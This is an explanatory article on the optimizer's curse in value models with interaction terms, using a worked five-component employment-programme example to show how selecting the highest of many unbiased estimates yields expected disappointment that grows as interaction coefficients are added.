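# The Optimizer's Curse in Value Models with Many Interaction Terms

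## What is a value model with interaction terms?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It arises when people rank options by noisy estimates and take the top one. Many such rankings come from a value model, a formula that calculates each option's value from its features using coefficients estimated from data. The simplest value models add up a separate contribution for each feature. Richer ones also contain interaction terms, which are coefficients for groups of features whose joint value differs from the sum of their separate values. The curse usually gets worse as the number of interaction terms grows.

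Interaction terms are still useful when the value of one choice depends on others. A bike-sharing company choosing where to put stations cannot value each location separately, because a station's usefulness depends on which other stations exist. *Bayesian Optimization of Combinatorial Structures* (Baptista and Poloczek, 2018) gives this example, along with drug absorption, which depends on the combination of chemical groups in the molecule. *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* (Otwinowski and Plotkin, 2014) studies value models in which the options are genotypes and the value is reproductive success. Biologists call interactions between genetic sites "epistasis", meaning that the contribution of one site depends on the state of others.

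### A programme with five components

Suppose a city wants to help long-term unemployed people into work and can offer five components: job coaching, childcare, a training course, a travel pass and a cash grant. A programme can include any combination of these, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible programmes, or bundles, including the empty one. The city pilots all 32 and collects ten ratings of each, 320 in total, on a scale where higher is better. Ratings of the same bundle vary because raters, sites and participants differ, with a standard deviation of one point (s = 1). The true value of a bundle is the average rating it would get if the city could keep rating it forever.

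A factorial design tests every combination of its factors, and it is balanced if every combination gets the same number of observations. The city is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but real experiments use this design too. In *E‐cigarette support for smoking cessation*, Kimber, Sideropoulos and colleagues (2023) tested five kinds of online help for smokers who wanted to switch to e-cigarettes, covering advice on the device, advice on nicotine strength, advice on flavour, a sheet about relative harms, and a series of text messages. They randomly assigned 1,214 people in the UK among the 32 combinations and asked them twelve weeks later whether they had stayed off cigarettes for the past four weeks.

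No component had a detectable main effect, meaning an effect of its own regardless of the other components. But combining flavour advice with text messages raised the odds of abstinence (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.14). A team looking only at components one by one would probably have found nothing. But five components make ten pairs, and this was the only pair to reach significance, so Kimber and colleagues' word for it, "promising", seems about right.

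### When the whole differs from the sum of its parts

Take coaching and childcare on their own, and suppose that the true values are these:

| | No childcare | Childcare |
|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 4 | 5 |
| Coaching | 5 | 8 |

Coaching and childcare each add 1 to the base value of 4 when offered alone, so adding their effects gives 6 for the two together. The true value is 8, perhaps because parents skip coaching sessions when they have no childcare. The extra 2 comes from combining the two components.

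To turn the table into a formula, let x₁ be +1 if coaching is in the bundle and −1 if it is out, and let x₂ do the same for childcare. Then

V = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is +1 when both components are in or both are out, and −1 when only one is in. The four values in the table give the coefficients β₀ = 5.5, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 and β₁₂ = 0.5. For the full pair the formula gives 5.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 8, and for coaching alone it gives 5.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 5.

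With this coding, the intercept β₀ is the average value of all the bundles. The main effect β₁ is half the average gain from adding coaching. That gain is 1 without childcare and 3 with it, so it averages 2 and β₁ is 1. The interaction β₁₂ is a quarter of the surplus. If the pair had been worth only 5, so that either component made the other redundant, β₁₂ would have been −0.25 and the pair would have been worth 1 less than addition predicts.

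Coding "in" as 1 and "out" as 0 instead gives V = 4 + x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ for the same table. The intercept is then the value of the empty bundle, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is the surplus of 2. Otwinowski and Plotkin consider the 0/1 coding natural when there is an obvious reference case, such as the unmutated form of a gene, and the +1/−1 coding more suitable when there is none. Both codings give the same predictions, but the running example keeps +1 and −1 because they make estimation much simpler.

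Interactions can occur where nobody expects them. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2026) describes a chemical pilot plant whose three factors were temperature, concentration and the choice between two catalysts. Raising the temperature by 20 °C increased the yield by an average of 13 units with catalyst A and 33 with catalyst B, though the two catalysts were supposedly the same substance from different suppliers. The plant's highest observed yields came from catalyst B at the higher temperature, and an additive model, which has only main effects, would have understated them.

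The philosopher G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* writes the value of such a whole as a + b + c, where c corresponds to the surplus of 2 in the 0/1 formula. Moore was writing about intrinsic value, and philosophers still dispute the principle. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) sets out how defenders of plain addition reply, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle itself. Still, the principle is one reason not to build additivity into a value model from the start.

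### Counting the coefficients

With more than two features the formula grows in the same way:

V = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The first sum runs over single features, the second over pairs, the third over triples, and so on up to the one term that contains every feature. The number of features in a term is its order. A third-order term is needed when the interaction between two features depends on a third. For example, coaching and childcare might reinforce each other strongly for people on the training course but hardly at all for everyone else.

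A set of n features has n main effects and n(n−1)/2 pairs. An intercept plus one term for every possible group of features makes 2ⁿ terms, which is also the number of bundles. A model with all of these terms is called saturated. Because it has as many coefficients as there are bundles, it can reproduce any table of bundle values. For the city's five components, the 32 terms are 1 intercept, 5 main effects, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five.

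| Features (n) | Intercept and main effects | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |

The count in the additive column grows linearly with n. Going from 5 features to 20 multiplies it by 3.5, but multiplies the saturated model's count by more than 30,000. Baptista and Poloczek give the saturated model as the general case, call it impractical for this reason, and include no interactions beyond pairs. Modellers of fitness landscapes usually do the same.

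Even a model limited to pairwise interactions can have too many terms for the available data. For HIV, Otwinowski and Plotkin cite an experiment that measured about 70,000 genotypes out of roughly 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible ones. Eighteen hundred yes/no features make about 1.6 million pairs, more than twenty for every genotype measured. The city has far more data relative to the size of its model, with 320 ratings for at most 32 coefficients.

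### From ratings to coefficients

The city cannot observe the true coefficients. It has 320 ratings, each equal to a bundle's true value plus noise, a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. An estimate is a guess at a true quantity, computed from such data. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the ratings and the model's predictions.

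In general this means solving a system of simultaneous equations in which the answer for one coefficient depends on the answers for all the others. Balance and +1/−1 coding together remove that dependence. *Chapter 6. Supplemental Text Material*, a textbook supplement on West Virginia University's statistics site, works this out for two components with one observation of each bundle. The values of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ each add up to zero across the four bundles, and so does the product of any two of them. Every cross term therefore drops out of the equations, and the estimate of the interaction is simply

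b₁₂ = (neither − coaching only − childcare only + both) / 4

The same method applies to the city's 320 ratings. The estimate of the coaching–childcare interaction is the average of the ratings after each is multiplied by its bundle's value of x₁x₂. The 160 ratings of bundles with both components or neither count positively, and the 160 for bundles with exactly one count negatively. Estimating the main effect of the cash grant, or the single fifth-order term, uses the same 320 ratings with a different pattern of plus and minus signs.

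Terms that do not disturb one another in this way are orthogonal, so the estimate for one does not change when the others are added to or removed from the model. In Rocke's fits to the pilot-plant data with 0/1 coding, the temperature coefficient is 23 in the additive model and 12 in the model with interactions. It changes because it measures the average effect of temperature in the first model, but the effect when the other two factors are at their low settings in the second. With +1/−1 coding, the coefficient is 11.5 in both models.

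If the city threw its ratings away and collected 320 fresh ones, b₁₂ would come out slightly different. The standard deviation of an estimate over many such repetitions is its standard error. For a balanced +1/−1 design it takes three steps to find:

- Each estimate is a sum of N ratings with plus or minus signs, divided by N.
- The noise in each rating has variance s². A minus sign makes no difference to a variance, so the N independent ratings together contribute Ns².
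- Dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², which leaves s²/N.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, s/√N. With s = 1 and N = 320, it is 1/√320, or about 0.056. The calculation doesn't depend on which term the signs belong to, so the intercept, the main effects and the fifth-order interaction all have the same standard error. For Rocke's pilot plant, with 16 runs and an estimated noise of 2.83, the formula gives 2.83/√16 ≈ 0.707, which matches the standard error the software reports for all eight coefficients.

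The coefficients still share a single standard error even if raters disagree more about some bundles than about others. *Chapter 6. Supplemental Text Material* shows that the variances of the bundles contribute equally to the variance of every coefficient, so replacing s² with their average is enough.

Balance is harder to do without. If the city had mostly piloted childcare together with coaching, the ratings would contain little information about either one alone, and the standard errors would be larger. Data that don't come from a designed experiment are usually unbalanced in this way. Otwinowski and Plotkin describe the problem for genotypes sampled from an evolving population, where shared ancestry and selection correlate the states of different sites. If the model contains the right terms, this correlation does not bias the coefficients, but it can increase their variance.

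For the city, an interaction of 0.5 is easy to distinguish from zero when the standard error is 0.056. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 19 out of 20 repetitions. Real interactions are often much smaller relative to the noise.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all those repetitions equals the true quantity. The city gets only one set of ratings, so even with an unbiased procedure, its estimate of a true 0.5 may well be 0.44 or 0.57. Least squares is unbiased when the noise averages zero and the model contains every term that matters. If the errors are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, then by the Gauss–Markov theorem least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased method that takes weighted sums of the data. A biased method can still have a smaller mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square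 of the bias, because accepting a little bias sometimes reduces the variance a lot.

The condition about missing terms matters more for bundles than for coefficients. An additive model fitted to the coaching and childcare table without noise gives the correct value of 1 for both main effects, because of orthogonality. But it gives a value of 7.5 for the full pair, whose true value is 8.

The saturated model includes every possible term, so it has 32 coefficients for 32 bundles. Least squares therefore reproduces each bundle's average rating exactly, and a bundle's estimated value depends only on its own ten ratings. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A typical estimate misses the bundle's true value by roughly a quarter to a third of a point, and estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

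## Why does choosing the highest estimate lead to disappointment?

If the city funds the programme with the highest average rating, it should expect that programme to fall short of its rating, even though all 32 estimates are unbiased. Both merit and a chance overestimate can help a programme reach the top, so the error in the top estimate is more likely to be positive than negative.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it holds very generally. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and the expected disappointment is the average of this difference over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler thought the effect might be one reason executives are sceptical of analysts' results.

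### The proof

Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option. In every repetition,

est(pick) − true(pick) ≥ est(best) − true(pick) ≥ est(best) − true(best)

The difference est(pick) − true(pick) is at least as large as est(best) − true(best), because the pick has the highest estimate and the best option has the highest true value.

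We then average both sides over all the repetitions. The best option is the same every time because it depends only on the true values. Its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

The argument doesn't require normally distributed noise, equally noisy estimates or independent errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which gives the same proof, adds that, exact ties aside, expected disappointment is positive unless the best option is certain to be chosen.

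### Three options worth nothing

The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option is always worth zero, so the disappointment equals the highest of the three estimates, which averages 0.85.

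The highest estimate is negative only if all three estimates are, which happens one time in eight. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) extends this reasoning to the whole distribution. If F(v) is the chance that a single estimate falls below v, the chance that all n estimates do is F(v)ⁿ. For three options, the probability density of the highest estimate is therefore that of a single estimate multiplied by 3F(v)². The multiplier is below 1 for the lowest 58% of values and above 1 for the rest, so the distribution shifts toward higher values.

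The result scales with the noise. If the standard deviation were 10, expected disappointment would be 8.5. It also grows with the number of options, as Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options show:

| Number of options | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations of the noise) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options, the expected disappointment is around 2 standard deviations of the estimates, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. It grows more slowly as options are added because a new option changes the maximum only if its estimate beats all the earlier ones, and the tenth of ten equally good options has a one in ten chance of that.

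The city has 32 independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.32. If all 32 programmes were equally good, the highest estimate would exceed that programme's true value by about 0.65 points on average, roughly twice the standard error.

Making many small choices instead of one large one doesn't cancel the error. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a planner who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many groups, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan. If the two options in each group are equal, the planner overestimates each winner by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Averaging over more groups brings the plan's error closer to that figure, not to zero.

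### When the options really differ

Smith and Winkler say that equal true values are, in a sense, the worst possible case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. They then set the three true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the noise at 1. As Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often. In the limit it is always chosen, and there is no disappointment on average because its estimate is unbiased.

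Picking the wrong option also leads to regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. In the table below, the chance of picking the best option and the expected disappointment come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The regret column is calculated directly from the same set-up.

| Step between true values (Δ) | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
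|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Expected disappointment falls slowly as the step Δ between the options' true values grows. When Δ is as large as the noise, expected disappointment is still 0.54, almost two-thirds of its value for equal options. The original article printed 0.22 for this case, and its figures for every other Δ above zero were also too low. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out the mistake, which Smith and Winkler traced to their simulation model. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, which reproduce the original page.

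Regret and disappointment also depend differently on Δ, the gap between the options' true values. Regret is zero when the options are equally good, because no choice is wrong, and small when they are far apart, because wrong choices are rare. It peaks when Δ is a little smaller than the noise. Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good.

### The inflated estimate and the worse choice

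Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two harms in a study of randomized experiments that compare several treatments. Their identity, in the terms used here, is

disappointment = (highest estimate − true value of the best option) + regret

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with all three quantities. There are ten boxes of coins, each labeled with a number. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Someone who takes that box gets 45 coins, so the disappointment is 15. Of this, 10 is the amount by which the label exceeds the 50 coins in the best box, and 5 is regret, the difference between those 50 coins and the 45 received.

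When the estimates are unbiased, the term in brackets averages zero or more, so expected regret cannot exceed expected disappointment. In the table above, subtracting regret from disappointment at Δ = 1 gives 0.22, the figure Smith and Winkler first printed. In the other rows, the difference is within 0.02 of their original figures. Smith and Winkler don't describe the bug in their correction, but their simulation probably compared the top estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

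Regret depends only on which option the chooser takes. If the city lowered the rating by half a point after picking its programme, its forecast might improve, but the people in the programme would be no better off. An accurate forecast still helps the city judge whether the benefits justify the cost. Gelman similarly writes that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and not in bad decisions.

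Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected average to keep regret low. But they assume that outcomes are equally variable under every treatment. That assumption fails for the coin boxes, where choosing the highest label leads to the wrong box.

### Errors that the options share

The assumption that errors are independent is often unrealistic. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing several ways to develop the same oil field. If the company overestimates the amount of oil in the ground, it will overestimate the value of every plan.

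An example with two equally good options illustrates the effect. The analyst overestimates or underestimates each option's value by 1, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so expected disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so expected disappointment is zero. If they always go opposite ways, one estimate is always too high and expected disappointment is 1.

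In general, an estimate can contain a shared error and an error of its own:

estimate = true value + shared error + own error

The shared error raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the regret. If the shared error averages zero, expected disappointment depends only on the separate errors.

When options are equally good and their normally distributed errors have a correlation of ρ between every pair, the part of the error unique to each option makes up a fraction 1 − ρ of the total variance, so expected disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. With three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.60.

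An error shared by all the estimates may not average zero. If all the city's raters were half a point too generous, every estimate would be half a point too high. The city would still choose the same programme and regret would be unchanged, but expected disappointment would rise by half a point. A large gap between forecasts and outcomes therefore does not by itself show that anyone chose poorly.

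### Right on average, and still too high

It may seem contradictory for an estimate to be unbiased and yet too high on average. The two statements are about different averages.

Let A be one of the three options worth zero in the example. Its estimate averages zero over all repetitions. In the third of repetitions where A has the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, and in the other two-thirds it averages about −0.42. The estimate is unbiased over the full set of repetitions, but someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate acts on A's estimate only in the third where it averages 0.85.

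A similar problem arises even for an option that nobody has selected. Suppose half of all programmes are worth 5 and half are worth 6, and each estimate has an error of −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. A programme worth 6 gets estimates of 5, 6 and 7 equally often. These average 6, so the estimate is unbiased given the true value.

Going from the estimate back to the true value gives a different answer:

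- An estimate of 7 can only come from a programme worth 6, so it is always 1 too high.
- An estimate of 6 comes equally often from a programme worth 6 and from one worth 5 with an error of +1. The average true value is 5.5, so the estimate is 0.5 too high on average.
- Estimates of 5 and 4 are too low on average, by 0.5 and 1.

When the city chooses, it knows its estimates but not the true values, so it needs the average true value given the estimates. Unbiasedness instead describes the average estimate given the true value. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* picked out as crucial.

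The average true value given an estimate depends on how common different true values are. If 90% of programmes were worth 5, an estimate of 6 would indicate a much lower true value on average. Finding this average therefore takes some knowledge of the options beyond the estimate. With that knowledge, a chooser can rank options by their average true value given the data and expect no disappointment. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is based on this idea.

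### Before the curse had its name

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the same mechanism in 1971. They were trying to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. When several companies bid for a tract, the winner tends to be the one whose experts overestimated its value most. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes their conclusion that a company's estimates may be correct on average for all the tracts it bids on and still too high for those it wins.

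Economists call this the winner's curse, a name that Berman and colleagues and many others now also use for the effect in experiments. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes two versions: the winning bidder may lose money, or may merely get something worth less than its experts estimated. The second, milder version corresponds to disappointment, and it can happen even when the purchase is profitable.

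Thaler also reports an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but over 48 auctions the winning bid averaged $10.01. Selecting the most optimistic bidder more than offset the group's underestimate.

In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of the same object, whereas the city itself estimates the values of many different programmes. In 1974, Brown considered a case closer to the city's, in which a firm examines many investment projects and funds only a few. He argued that the funded projects will tend to earn less than forecast, even if the forecasts are unbiased for the full set.

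Harrison and March generalized the point in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise" and showed that it arises in decisions with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler applies their result to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it will hire, and the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

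## Why does the gap grow as interaction terms are added?

Adding interaction terms widens the gap because each extra coefficient has its own estimation error, which enters the estimated value of every programme. Extra coefficients also make the errors of different programmes less alike, so the search has more chances to find a large error. The growth does not come from having more options, because the city chooses among the same 32 programmes whichever model it uses.

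### Every coefficient adds noise to every bundle

With +1/−1 coding, a bundle's estimated value is the sum of all p estimated coefficients, each with a plus or minus sign. In a balanced design, every coefficient has an error with variance s²/N, and the errors of different coefficients are uncorrelated. The variances therefore add up, whatever the signs:

variance of the error in a bundle's estimated value = p s²/N

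The formula gives the same figure for every bundle, even a programme that offers only the travel pass. The coaching–childcare term equals +1 rather than 0 when a programme includes neither, so an error in its coefficient shifts the estimate for the travel pass by the full amount of the error.

For the city's 320 ratings, with s = 1, the formula gives:

| Model | Coefficients (p) | Standard deviation of a programme's error |
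|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 0.14 |
| Up to pairs | 16 | 0.22 |
| Up to triples | 26 | 0.29 |
| Saturated | 32 | 0.32 |

The saturated model estimates each programme's value from that programme's ten ratings, whereas the additive model uses all 320, so a single rater's mistake affects its estimates less. If one rater rates a programme one point too high, the model's estimate for that programme rises by p/N, which is 0.02 points in the additive model and 0.1 in the saturated one.

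The formula covers only noise. An additive model also makes systematic errors if real interactions exist.

### Why added noise raises the top estimate

Suppose the city adds interaction terms to its additive model, and the true interactions are all zero. Each programme's new estimate is then its old estimate plus a new error. If the noise in the ratings is normally distributed, the uncorrelated errors of different coefficients are also independent, so the new errors average zero whatever the old estimates were.

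Call the programme with the highest old estimate the old favourite.

- The highest new estimate is at least as high as the old favourite's new estimate.
- The old favourite's new estimate is its old estimate plus an error that averages zero.
- On average, therefore, the highest new estimate is at least as high as the highest old one.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of those numbers. Lam and Qian (2018) use the same step in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* to derive the optimistic bias of the top estimate.

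If all the programmes are equally good, the expected disappointment rises by exactly as much as the expected top estimate, but regret stays at zero. Where interactions are real, regret may fall, because a model that includes them can find a better programme than the additive model would.

### The same ratings under two models

Let all 32 programmes have the same true value, so that any differences between their estimates are noise.

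In the additive model, the programme with the highest estimate includes every component with a positive estimated main effect and leaves out the rest. Each main effect therefore adds its absolute value to the top estimate. The true main effects are zero, so these absolute values are pure error. A normal error with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The intercept's error is common to all programmes and averages zero, which leaves

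expected top error = n × (s/√N) × √(2/π)

For the city this is 5 × 0.056 × 0.80, or about 0.22 points.

In the saturated model, the expected top error is the 0.65 points calculated earlier for 32 independent estimates, or 2.07 times their standard deviation of 0.316. The city's ratings and programmes are the same in both cases, but adding 26 interaction terms whose true values are all zero has roughly tripled the expected disappointment.

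With ten components there are 1,024 programmes, and rating each one ten times gives 10,240 ratings. The expected top error in the additive model falls to 10 × 0.0099 × 0.80, or about 0.08, because the city has 32 times as many ratings but fewer than twice as many coefficients. In the saturated model, the number of coefficients grows as fast as the number of ratings, so each programme's error still has a standard deviation of 0.316. But the highest of 1,024 such errors averages 3.25 standard deviations, so the expected disappointment rises to 1.03 even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

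### Stopping at pairs

When the model includes main effects and pairs, the errors overlap in a complicated way, so there is no equally simple formula for the expected top error, but an upper bound is easier to find. Suppose there are M bundles whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and let t be any positive number.

- By Jensen's inequality, exp(t × expected maximum) is no larger than the average of exp(t × maximum).
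- The maximum is one of the M errors, so exp(t × maximum) is no larger than the sum of exp(t × error) over all the bundles.
- For a single normal error, exp(t × error) averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the sum averages M exp(t²σ²/2).
- Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln M)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln M)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln M).

With 2ⁿ bundles and an error variance of p s²/N, the bound becomes

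expected top error ≤ √(2n ln 2) × √(p s²/N)

The argument doesn't require independent errors, so the bound holds for any of the city's models. The bound is somewhat loose. For the saturated model with five components, it gives 0.83, while the actual figure is 0.65.

| Model | 5 components, 320 ratings | 10 components, 10,240 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Up to pairs | at most 0.59 | at most 0.28 |
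| Saturated | 0.65 | 1.03 |

With ten components, stopping at pairs avoids most of the saturated model's disappointment. The pairs model has 56 coefficients to estimate instead of 1,024.

Statistical physics gives a more exact answer for large n. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model describes a disordered magnet made of n spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every pair of spins interacts with a random strength, and physicists look for the arrangement with the lowest energy. Finding the top bundle when the pairwise coefficients are pure noise is the same mathematical problem, with features in place of spins. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) explains that the maximum in this problem also determines, to leading order, the largest number of links that can run between two groups when a large, sparse random network is split in two.

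*Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs* (Dembo, Montanari and Sen, 2015) gives the constant for this problem as 0.76321 ± 0.00003. In the units used here, the expected top error is therefore about 0.763 × n^1.5 × s/√N when n is large. The upper bound approaches 0.833 × n^1.5 × s/√N, which is only about 9% too high. The contribution from main effects grows only in proportion to n, so adding all the pairs to a large additive model multiplies the expected top error by nearly √n if the number of observations stays the same.

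### Errors that become less alike

The errors of two programmes are correlated because they contain the same coefficient errors, some with the same sign and some with opposite signs. In a balanced design, the correlation is the number of terms with the same sign in both programmes minus the number with opposite signs, all divided by p.

Take two programmes that differ only in whether they include childcare. In the additive model, the childcare term changes sign and the other five terms don't, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the pairs model, childcare appears in its main effect and in four pairs, so five terms change sign and 11 don't. The correlation drops to (11 − 5)/16, or 0.375. In the saturated model, half of the 32 terms contain childcare, so the correlation is zero.

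| Number of components in which two programmes differ | Additive | Up to pairs | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 0.375 | 0 |

The figure at the bottom of the pairs column is positive even though the two programmes are complete opposites. Reversing both members of a pair leaves their product unchanged, so the two programmes have the same sign in all ten pairs.

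Correlation matters because the errors that two programmes share cancel when we compare them. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, applies this to simulations, where using the same random sample for two options can give a much more precise estimate of their difference than drawing a separate sample for each.

When two of the city's programmes differ in a single component, only the terms containing that component remain in the difference between their estimated values. There is one such term in the additive model, five in the pairs model and 16 in the saturated model. Each adds 4s²/N to the variance of the difference, so its standard deviation is 0.11 in the additive model, 0.25 in the pairs model and 0.45 in the saturated model. In the saturated model, a component that does nothing can easily look valuable, at least when combined with some particular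 set of other components.

Noisier estimates account for more of the growth in disappointment than lower correlation does. With five components, going from the additive to the saturated model multiplies the standard deviation of each programme's error by 2.3. The expected top error also rises from 1.63 to 2.07 of these standard deviations, a factor of 1.27, because the errors are now independent. Together, the two factors triple the disappointment. With ten components, the factors are 9.6 and 1.35. As n grows further, the factor due to lower correlation levels off near 1.5, while the factor due to noisier estimates keeps growing.

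### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

So far the options have been bundles in a balanced experiment. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a more general formula for problems in which someone uses data to choose a decision described by one or more continuous numbers. They work with costs instead of values, so the disappointment is the true cost of the chosen decision minus its apparent cost in the data. For a decision with no constraints, chosen to minimize the average cost in the data,

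expected disappointment ≈ Tr(I⁻¹J)/N

The matrix I contains the second derivatives of the expected cost at the best decision, so it measures how sharply the cost rises as the decision moves away from the best one. The matrix J is the average of gg′, where g is the gradient of the cost for one observation. It measures how much the change in the decision that would lower the cost varies between observations. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

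Suppose the city must set a daily staffing level at a job centre, and the cost is the squared difference between staffing and demand. Demand has variance σ². The staffing level that minimises the cost over N days of data is the average demand on those days. The second derivative of the cost is 2, so I = 2. The gradient is twice the difference between staffing and demand, so J = 4σ². The formula therefore gives an expected disappointment of 2σ²/N.

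A direct calculation gives the same result. The average squared difference over the past N days has an expected value of σ²(1 − 1/N), because the staffing level was fitted to those days. Over future days it is σ²(1 + 1/N), because average demand in the sample differs from the true mean. Each effect contributes σ²/N to the gap. Paulsen and Söhl (2017) call these effects noise fit and estimation error in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, and derive a correction for investment strategies that is proportional to the number of fitted parameters.

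If the city sets staffing at D job centres, the disappointment is D times as large, or 2Dσ²/N. The Akaike information criterion, which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1974, has a similar term. It compares statistical models by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for each parameter. Iyengar and colleagues show that it is a special case of their formula, in which the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to an observation. If one of the candidate parameter values describes the data correctly, I and J are equal, so I⁻¹J is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of parameters. The expected disappointment is then D/N per observation.

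In other problems, the bias depends on more than the number of parameters. Iyengar and colleagues attribute it to using the same observations to fit the parameters and to judge the resulting decision. Each observation shifts the fitted parameters, and the bias is large when that shift tends to make the decision look better on the same observation. Adding parameters usually increases the bias, because each observation can then move the fit further.

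One of their examples compares two ways of choosing the weights of two assets in a portfolio, each of which fits two numbers to the data. Choosing the weights that gave the best result in the data has a larger bias than estimating the assets' average returns and calculating the weights from them. But the second method makes the worse choice, because it wrongly assumes that the two returns are independent. Even with unlimited data, it gives weights of 0.21 and 0.42, when the best weights are 0.04 and 0.41.

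### How fast more data closes the gap

In the staffing example, disappointment is proportional to 1/N, so four times as much data reduces it to a quarter. The error in the staffing level shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, but the cost curve is almost flat near the best level, so a small error raises the cost by an amount proportional to the error's square. The same reasoning applies to other smooth problems with a clear optimum. Iyengar and colleagues assume that the expected cost is smooth and that I has an inverse, so their formula cannot be applied directly to linear problems. It also does not cover a choice among 32 separate programmes.

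When several discrete options are equally good, the option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. Each error is proportional to 1/√N, and there is no flat curve to reduce its effect. If the city collected four times as many ratings and all 32 programmes were equally good, the saturated model's disappointment would fall only from 0.65 to 0.33.

Kleywegt and Shapiro show in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* that, when choosing from a finite set with a large sample, the error in the top estimate behaves like the most favourable error among the truly best options. If one option is uniquely best, there is only one such error, and it averages zero. The chance of picking any other option then falls exponentially as the sample grows. If several options tie for best, the bias is of order 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Near ties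 have a similar effect until the sample is large enough to separate the options.

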